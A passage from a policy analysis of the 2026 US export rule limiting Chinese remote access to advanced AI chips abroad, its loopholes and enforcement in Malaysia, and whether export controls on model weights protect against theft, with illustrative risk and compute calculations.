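The developer could not easily train one model across all of them, because connections between distant sites are much slower than those within a data center. But it could train a different model at each site, or train at one while the others generate and grade answers for reinforcement learning. It could also train one model across distant sites with a method such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo, in which each site works through hundreds of steps before exchanging updates. This greatly reduces the traffic between sites but makes training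 more complicated.

If the developer connected the ten sites in this way, BIS could argue that they had become linked. But the operators might not know of one another, and they would then lack the knowledge that the rule requires. BIS could address this by counting everything one customer rents anywhere, but no single operator could calculate that total, so BIS would need a central register of large rentals.

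Splitting a contract across sites becomes less practical as the contract grows. At 300 B200s per site, INF Tech would need eight unlinked data centers and ByteDance would need 120. Malaysia has 117 data centers in total (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

The threshold is less clear for an operator with several small Chinese customers. If five such customers each rent 200 H100s at one site, none exceeds 12 million TPP, but together they do. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies", which could mean adding them together. If customers are counted separately, a Chinese group might stay under the threshold by dividing its rental among subsidiaries, though BIS could treat this as indirect supply to the parent.

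A second part of the rule makes splitting harder in five countries. BIS now requires a license for any shipment of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the exemption depends on monthly reports. The exemption does not override section 744.24, so Oracle would still need a license for new chips to expand its cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia.

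### What stays outside the rule

The end-use control effectively does not cover data centers in the United States, although BIS wrote that it applies to data centers "wherever located". Shipping a chip from California to Virginia is not an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A Shanghai developer can therefore still rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license, as long as the work does not support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

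US authorities can demand records from American data centers and quickly cut off a customer, which is one reason to treat these data centers more leniently. But BIS never finished its 2024 proposal to make cloud providers identify foreign customers, so a Chinese company using a shell company might attract little attention in Virginia. It could train a much larger model there than the rule allows it to train in Malaysia without a license. Both versions of the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control such rentals.

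Using a hosted model through an API also remains mostly outside the rule. If the model runs in the United States, there is no chip export to license. If it runs in Singapore, a Chinese company that sends it prompts arguably gets "indirect access" to the chips there, and BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them. But few customers would reach the threshold. At its peak, Alibaba's distillation campaign made nearly three million exchanges a day with Claude. If each answer contained 3,000 tokens and each H100 generated 500 tokens per second, the campaign would have needed only about 210 chips, so the rule is unlikely to do much about distillation.

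The rule covers only chips that are subject to the EAR. These include most advanced chips made abroad, because BIS kept its worldwide rule on foreign chips that depend on American technology, and few chips are made without any. BIS warned in May 2025 that even Huawei had probably used American technology, without the required license, to make its Ascend chips. A Malaysian data center that rented out Ascends might therefore violate American law, but the United States would have little leverage over an operator that bought all its chips from Huawei.

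False ownership is probably the most serious gap. Megaspeed, for example, had satisfied Nvidia's check for Chinese shareholders. The new rule makes suppliers check more carefully, and they can no longer treat a Chinese end customer as irrelevant. But if a Singapore company with convincing papers secretly rents chips for a Chinese developer, the operator may pass every check and still not know who its real customer is. The hidden developer could then rent far more than 750 H100s.

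Because the same rule abolished ECCN 4E091, a Chinese company that uses any of these gaps to train a model generally needs no license to transfer the weights to China.

### Who wrote the rule

BIS said in a press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS normally writes its own regulations. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

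The statement probably reflects the dispute between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. He left for Asia on the day of the announcement and expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping there.

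Who drafted the rule matters little to its legal force, because BIS issued it. It may matter more in practice, because BIS has to review the license applications and interpret terms such as "linked", and its press release suggests that it wanted to distance itself somewhat from the rule.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS described section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls" and made claims about the legal status of earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls those claims significant but "contestable". If the earlier projects were illegal, suppliers and data centers could face penalties for business that their lawyers had told them was allowed.

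The law firm Wiley Rein reads the earlier law differently than BIS does. In its analysis of the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the firm concludes from the 2009 and 2014 opinions that export controls did not previously bar data centers from serving customers in countries that could not freely receive the chips. It finds that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position but does not completely overturn it.

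BIS could argue that some past deals needed a license, because it says one was already required to export advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Chinese company paid for the hardware in advance and reserved all of it for years, as Alibaba may have done with Megaspeed, the operator arguably bought the chips for that company. This reasoning would not cover an operator that bought chips for general use and later found a Chinese tenant.

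BIS's description of the rule also weakens the broader claim. BIS called section 744.24 a "new control" and wrote that it was imposing restrictions "through this rule", which would have been largely unnecessary if ordinary rentals had already needed a license. Most earlier rentals seem to have been legal, except those that supported weapons or military intelligence and those where the Chinese customer was really the buyer.

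### Malaysia and enforcement

Malaysia has more at stake than most countries. Mustaffa reports that data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, worth 123.5 billion ringgit. A source in Shanghai who had managed a Malaysian project told him that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the new rules.

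That estimate comes from one anonymous source and concerns planned capacity. The source said operators had signed electricity contracts well ahead of demand and reserved half of that capacity for Chinese clients, so some of these projects might have failed anyway. A property consultant in Johor said investors had become more selective but had not left. Data centers that already serve online shops and social media companies may lose less business, partly because recommender systems are exempt.

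Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on November 18 that data centers should comply with the rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how they affected services to third parties. After BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the Malaysian government told data centers not to do business with Megaspeed or its affiliates.

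The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that by December 1 Johari had told parliament his officials lacked complete records of Nvidia's local customers. He asked how Malaysia could enforce the controls "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and requested a list of importers from the United States.

The new licenses should help with part of this problem, because applicants must tell BIS where their chips are going. BIS could share the importers' names with Malaysia, and Nvidia and the server makers have sales records for chips that arrived earlier. But a list of importers would be more useful for catching smugglers than for enforcing the limit on remote access. An inspector can count servers, but needs contracts, payment records and network logs to learn who uses them remotely. Customers can falsify some of these records,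 and BIS would often need the local government's help to obtain them.

Malaysia's cooperation also has limits. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the government would enforce export laws but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing in the country. The rule sets no such condition, but countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter export controls, so Malaysia has a strong reason to act against obvious violations.

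### China's response

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. A foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" and an attempt to apply American law abroad, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry said the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington did not change course. Both ministries also accused Washington of going back on understandings between the two countries, so the case-by-case license reviews could become part of the wider trade negotiations. BIS could ease tensions by granting more licenses without changing the rule.

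## Whether a control on weights adds security when theft is the main route

The November rule also removed ECCN 4E091, which had required a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Whether American models are less secure without it depends on how well a license requirement can protect against theft.

### The case against a weight control

A license requirement constrains only people who would ask permission before sending weights abroad, so it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. Developers would ask, but they have usually spent heavily on their models and make their money by selling access, so they already have a strong reason not to give anyone a copy. The requirement therefore affects only a few transfers, to recipients the companies have chosen carefully. It delays these transfers and may send the customers to foreign competitors.

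*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay by Michael Aaron Cody, makes a similar argument by comparing models with chips. Chips are heavy and come from a few producers, so governments can restrict them, but a trained model is a file that someone can send in seconds. Cody also recalls the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. By 1996 it had moved most commercial encryption to Commerce Department controls, after finding that it could not contain published mathematics.

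The encryption comparison fits open models better than closed ones. Encryption methods were already in print, whereas a closed model's weights are secret and stay on computers that the developer chooses. The weights are also harder to move than Cody suggests, since copying out a terabyte over a tightly limited connection could take centuries. But this protection comes from the developer's own defenses, which a license requirement does not by itself improve.

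The control burdened honest companies, but the burden is easy to exaggerate. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the Commerce Department calling the whole rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", but most of the rule concerned chips. ECCN 4E091 applied only to closed models above a very high threshold, so few developers would have needed a license, and those developers could afford lawyers. Even a modest gain in security might have justified the burden.

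### Fewer copies to guard

BIS argued in 2025 that each foreign copy of a model increased the risk of theft, and developers have commercial reasons to make them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, explains that training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters with tight controls, while serving customers spreads a model over rented chips, shared data centers and distant locations. The same weights may also stay in service for millions of requests, which gives a thief time to steal them.

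A simple model shows when the number of sites matters. If site i has a chance pᵢ of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft from n sites is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each term in parentheses is the chance that one site resists theft. The percentages below are illustrative, because nobody has published reliable estimates for real sites.

| Sites holding the weights | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
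|---|---|
| Ten sites at 5% each | 40% |
| Three sites at 5% each | 14% |
| Home site at 30%, no foreign sites | 30% |
| Home site at 30%, ten foreign sites at 1% each | 37% |
| Home site at 20%, ten foreign sites at 1% each | 28% |
| Home site at 30%, ten foreign sites at 5% each | 58% |

The best case for limiting copies is that, if all sites are equally secure, cutting their number from ten to three removes almost two-thirds of the risk of theft, even if no site improves its defenses.

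But the home site may be much riskier than the others, because most of the people who work with the weights are there. If its risk is 30 percent and the foreign sites are well guarded, closing all ten of them reduces the total risk only from 37 to 30 percent. The developer would do slightly better by keeping them open and cutting the risk at home to 20 percent. Closing foreign sites becomes worthwhile again if they are poorly guarded, as in the last row.

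The formula assumes that a theft at one site does not change the likelihood of a theft at another. But sites run by the same developer often share software, suppliers and administrators. In the extreme case, where the only way in is a single flaw shared by all ten sites, a 5 percent risk at each site means a combined risk of only 5 percent, and closing seven sites would not reduce it.

The formula can also understate the risk of an extra copy when sites are connected. An intruder at a weak foreign site might find passwords that work at headquarters, so opening that site would also increase the risk at home. But a state with one skilled team would probably concentrate on the weakest site, so a new site with better defenses than the rest might add very little risk.

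ECCN 4E091 mainly kept copies of model weights away from companies based outside the United States and allied countries. It did not limit the number of copies. American and allied companies could have held weights in most countries, and a developer could have opened any number of sites in the United States.

A direct security duty could limit copies more effectively. Congress could require developers of certain models to protect the weights to a stated standard wherever they kept them, including in the United States. The standard could limit developers to a few central copies, as RAND recommends at SL3, its security level for defending against criminal groups and disloyal employees. Customers in countries without a copy could still use the model through an API, though some would have slower service.

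### Security as a condition of a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wanted to use export controls to make companies protect their weights better. In explaining the 2025 rule, it wrote that advanced models could bring large benefits in the hands of "validated entities operating under secure conditions". Morrison Foerster reports that the agency described its aim as a "trusted technology ecosystem".

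BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) let companies store covered weights outside the United States and 18 low-risk destinations without a license only if they met detailed conditions. They had to keep the weights on machines that no other organization used, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify the data center every year. Anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence service of an arms-embargoed country could not have unescorted access.

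The company also had to limit how much data could leave through each connection to the weights. Any connection fast enough to extract the weights within six months could provide access only through a narrow, secured API. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63 kilobytes per second, which is 40 times the total output rate in RAND's example for SL4, the level meant to withstand most state hacking. The condition therefore left more room for a commercial service than RAND's example did.

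An American company would have had to meet these fairly demanding requirements to keep its weights in Brazil, but not to keep them in California. If the weights are most likely to be stolen from the home site, as in the example above, the requirements would not have addressed most of the risk.

BIS had one way to regulate security at developers' headquarters. Letting a foreign employee work with covered weights could be a deemed export, so BIS could have required a license for that access and made better security a condition. Instead, it exempted American developers' permanent employees. The exemption seems sensible, because a developer could have avoided such conditions by taking foreign researchers off the project, and spies could still have recruited its American employees.

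Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights, but those reasons don't cover all the harm from a theft. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model and used it secretly against hospitals or power companies, the developer might lose few customers, while the victims would suffer most of the harm. A developer that considered only its own losses would therefore spend too little on security. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an 80,000 Hours interview with the director of RAND's Meselson Center, discusses why even current best practices in cybersecurity may not keep such attackers out.

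In its study of security regulation, RAND questions relying on voluntary commitments, given competitive pressure and inconsistent approaches, but warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation. A legal duty that applied only to the most dangerous models would reduce that risk, but regulators would still have to identify those models and hire people able to inspect the defenses.

Such a duty would protect weights better than license conditions because it would apply whether or not a developer exported anything. It would probably require a new law, since ECRA gives BIS power over exports but not over how a company secures its own computers. BIS could restore license conditions sooner through a new rule, so they may be a useful temporary measure for foreign sites.

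A duty to guard unpublished weights may also raise First Amendment issues less directly than licensing would, if developers remain free to publish their weights. The 2025 data center conditions explicitly exempted intentional publication. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

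### Making stolen weights harder to use

A weight control can also affect people who deal with a model after someone steals it. If 4E091 had remained in force, sending covered weights to China without a license would have been an export violation, and General Prohibition Ten would have applied to anyone who knowingly dealt in them afterward. That could have included a data center that hosted the model knowing how it had left the United States. Now that the weights are generally EAR99, there may be no export violation to trigger the prohibition.

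An intelligence service would ignore an export control on model weights. A company with American customers, investors or suppliers would have more to lose, so the threat of penalties could make it harder for a state to share a stolen model widely. But the company could claim that it had only distilled the American model, and investigators might find that claim hard to disprove.

Other laws can already penalize many of the people who receive or benefit from stolen weights. The Economic Espionage Act covers people who knowingly receive stolen trade secrets, though prosecutors must also prove a further intent, such as to benefit someone other than the owner. The government can also impose sanctions, without a trial, on those who benefit from a theft, as it did in February 2026 against a Russian broker of trade secrets. When Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened sanctions over Chinese AI models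 in July, he also announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property, according to the Atlantic Council, a research organization. A control on weights would mainly add penalties for people who knew of the export violation but whose further intent prosecutors could not prove.

A security duty on developers cannot replace an export control as a way to punish a thief's customers, because the duty applies only to the company that was robbed. Congress could instead make it an offense to knowingly buy, run or pass on stolen model weights, whatever their export classification. It could then punish those who deal in stolen weights without requiring licenses for legitimate transfers.

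### Transfers that developers would choose to make

The objection to weight controls assumes that developers keep closed weights to themselves. Developers usually keep ownership of the weights, but *CloakLM* points out that they often run models on rented machines and in shared data centers. A developer can therefore have good reasons to put its weights in a data center that another company guards.

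Recipients can also leak weights that were lawfully shared with them, as happened in 2023 with a model Meta had given to selected researchers. Meta protected that model less than a company whose whole business depends on closed weights would protect its own.

A developer's interests can change, too. A foreign government might offer a very high price for its own copy of a model. If a developer were going bankrupt, its creditors might care more about the price of the weights than about keeping them secret. The caution of today's leading companies is weak evidence of what would happen in these cases.

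BIS's argument that transfers abroad increase risk is stronger here than for theft from headquarters, but its 2025 control was much broader than necessary. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that export control lists identify items by technical specifications. A threshold of 10²⁶ training operations does not show who wants the weights or how well they would protect them. BIS tried to account for this with exceptions, but it would still have reviewed applications from Brazilian and Chinese companies under the same presumption of denial.

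A narrower rule could require a license only for transfers of advanced closed weights to companies from D:5 countries or Macau, and to other places where BIS had evidence of a high risk of diversion. Few honest developers would have to apply. Unlike an is-informed letter, the rule would not depend on BIS learning of a sale in time.

A security standard would not do this job as well, because a Shanghai company could guard an American model's weights perfectly and still use the model for purposes the US government wanted to prevent. The government would need some control over who received the weights, which is the purpose of export law. This seems the best argument for a weight control, although it concerns sales and other voluntary transfers rather than espionage.

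### Chips for running a stolen model

Someone who steals a frontier model avoids much of the computing needed to develop one but still needs chips to run it. Morrison Foerster describes the American chip controls as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies need both to develop and to deploy frontier models.

Running a frontier model takes far less hardware than training one. At 40 percent efficiency, training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running its Kimi K3 model. Even if all 64 were as powerful as B200s, they would equal only 160 H100s, or about 0.5 percent of the training cluster.

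Suppose each H100 generates 500 tokens per second and each running copy of the model needs 40. The 160 H100s could then run about 2,000 copies at once, probably enough for a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. Chip controls can do very little to stop a government from getting that many H100s.

They matter more if the thief wants to use the model across a whole economy. On the same assumptions, running ten million copies would take about 800,000 H100s, which is more than a quarter of the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies own or rent. Those companies also need their chips for other work, including training their own models.

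Ord (2025) explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* why this limit may become more important. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more inference compute, the computing power the model uses while working on a task. If each task needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can handle only one percent as many tasks, and the 160 H100s would support the equivalent of about 20 copies.

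Ord gives a rough formula for comparing the two uses of computing power:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude in training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude in inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a thief can use only a hundredth of the developer's inference compute per task, the stolen model would perform roughly as if it had been trained with 1.4 (0.7 × 2) orders of magnitude less compute, or about 1/25 as much. Ord warns against relying too heavily on such formulas, because extra inference helps much more with some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, than with others.

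Extra computing power used for reasoning could also make stolen weights more valuable. Developers can use long reasoning during training to produce better data, then train a model to reach similar answers with less computation. Much of the benefit of the extra computing power is then already in the weights, and the thief gets it without repeating the computation. Ord considers the consequences of this kind of scaling more ambiguous.

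Recent policy has both weakened and strengthened the limit. Under the January 2026 changes that the Institute for Security and Technology describes, Chinese companies may again be able to buy H200 chips, which could run stolen models as well as lawful ones. But the November rule makes it harder to run stolen models on large numbers of rented chips abroad.

The November threshold is still high compared with what a thief needs. A data center could stay under the limit of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, and still run more than 9,000 copies on the assumptions above. A government might not want to put stolen weights on a foreign company's computers anyway, since the operator could discover them or another thief could take them.

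Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that chip controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources, but argues that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing a strong model cheaply. It attributes DeepSeek's success partly to better memory management. Similar improvements could help someone run a stolen model on fewer chips. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers have taken the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China, which contradicts Cody's claim that nobody can secretly move chips across borders in large numbers.

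Chip controls also give a rival a stronger reason to steal. Taking finished weights saves a country the computing power it would need to train its own frontier model, which matters more when it has few chips. Chip controls still limit how widely the thief can use the model, so this is not a good reason to abandon them. But developers need better security as the controls tighten.

### How fast a stolen model loses its value

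A thief who steals a model avoids the cost of training one like it. Ord cites an estimate that this cost has been falling by a factor of about four a year as chips and training methods improve. If the cost falls at a steady rate, the value of the stolen weights, measured this way, is

V(t) = V₀ / 4ᵗ

where V₀ is the value at the start and t is the time in years. The value halves every six months. A model that cost $200 million to train would be worth about $50 million after one year and $12.5 million after two.

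Security that only slows a thief down can still remove most of the benefit of theft, because models lose value over time. In RAND's example of an SL4 output limit, a thief would need about 15 months to remove a compressed 63-gigabyte version of a one-terabyte model. By then, the model would have lost about 82 percent of its original value. The delay only helps if the thief does not find a faster route, such as carrying a drive out of the building.

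Ord applies the fourfold decline to a case where developers stop increasing the computing power used for training. If training runs keep growing, each new model will be worth more to a thief when it appears, even though older models still lose value. A thief who stays inside the developer's network could also replace an aging copy with its successor.

The cost of training a replacement is also a poor measure of danger. A stolen model that can help someone design a biological weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. For hacking, the first weeks may matter most, before defenders have used similar models to find and fix the same flaws. A control that delayed access by a month could therefore be valuable against hacking but nearly worthless against biological weapons.

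For a commercial company, the value of stolen weights also depends on the alternatives, such as using a good open-weight model or paying a few million dollars to distill a hosted one. The closer these alternatives come to the stolen model's abilities, the less the company gains from theft and the less a weight control can protect.

A thief who wants to keep up with American developers needs to know how they build their models as well as what those models can do now. In a study that extends its work on weights to these methods, RAND notes that developers can keep weights in a central, secure place, while knowledge of how to train models is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Protecting the weights perfectly would still leave that knowledge exposed, and an engineer who takes it to a new job may help a rival for longer than a stolen copy of last year's model would.
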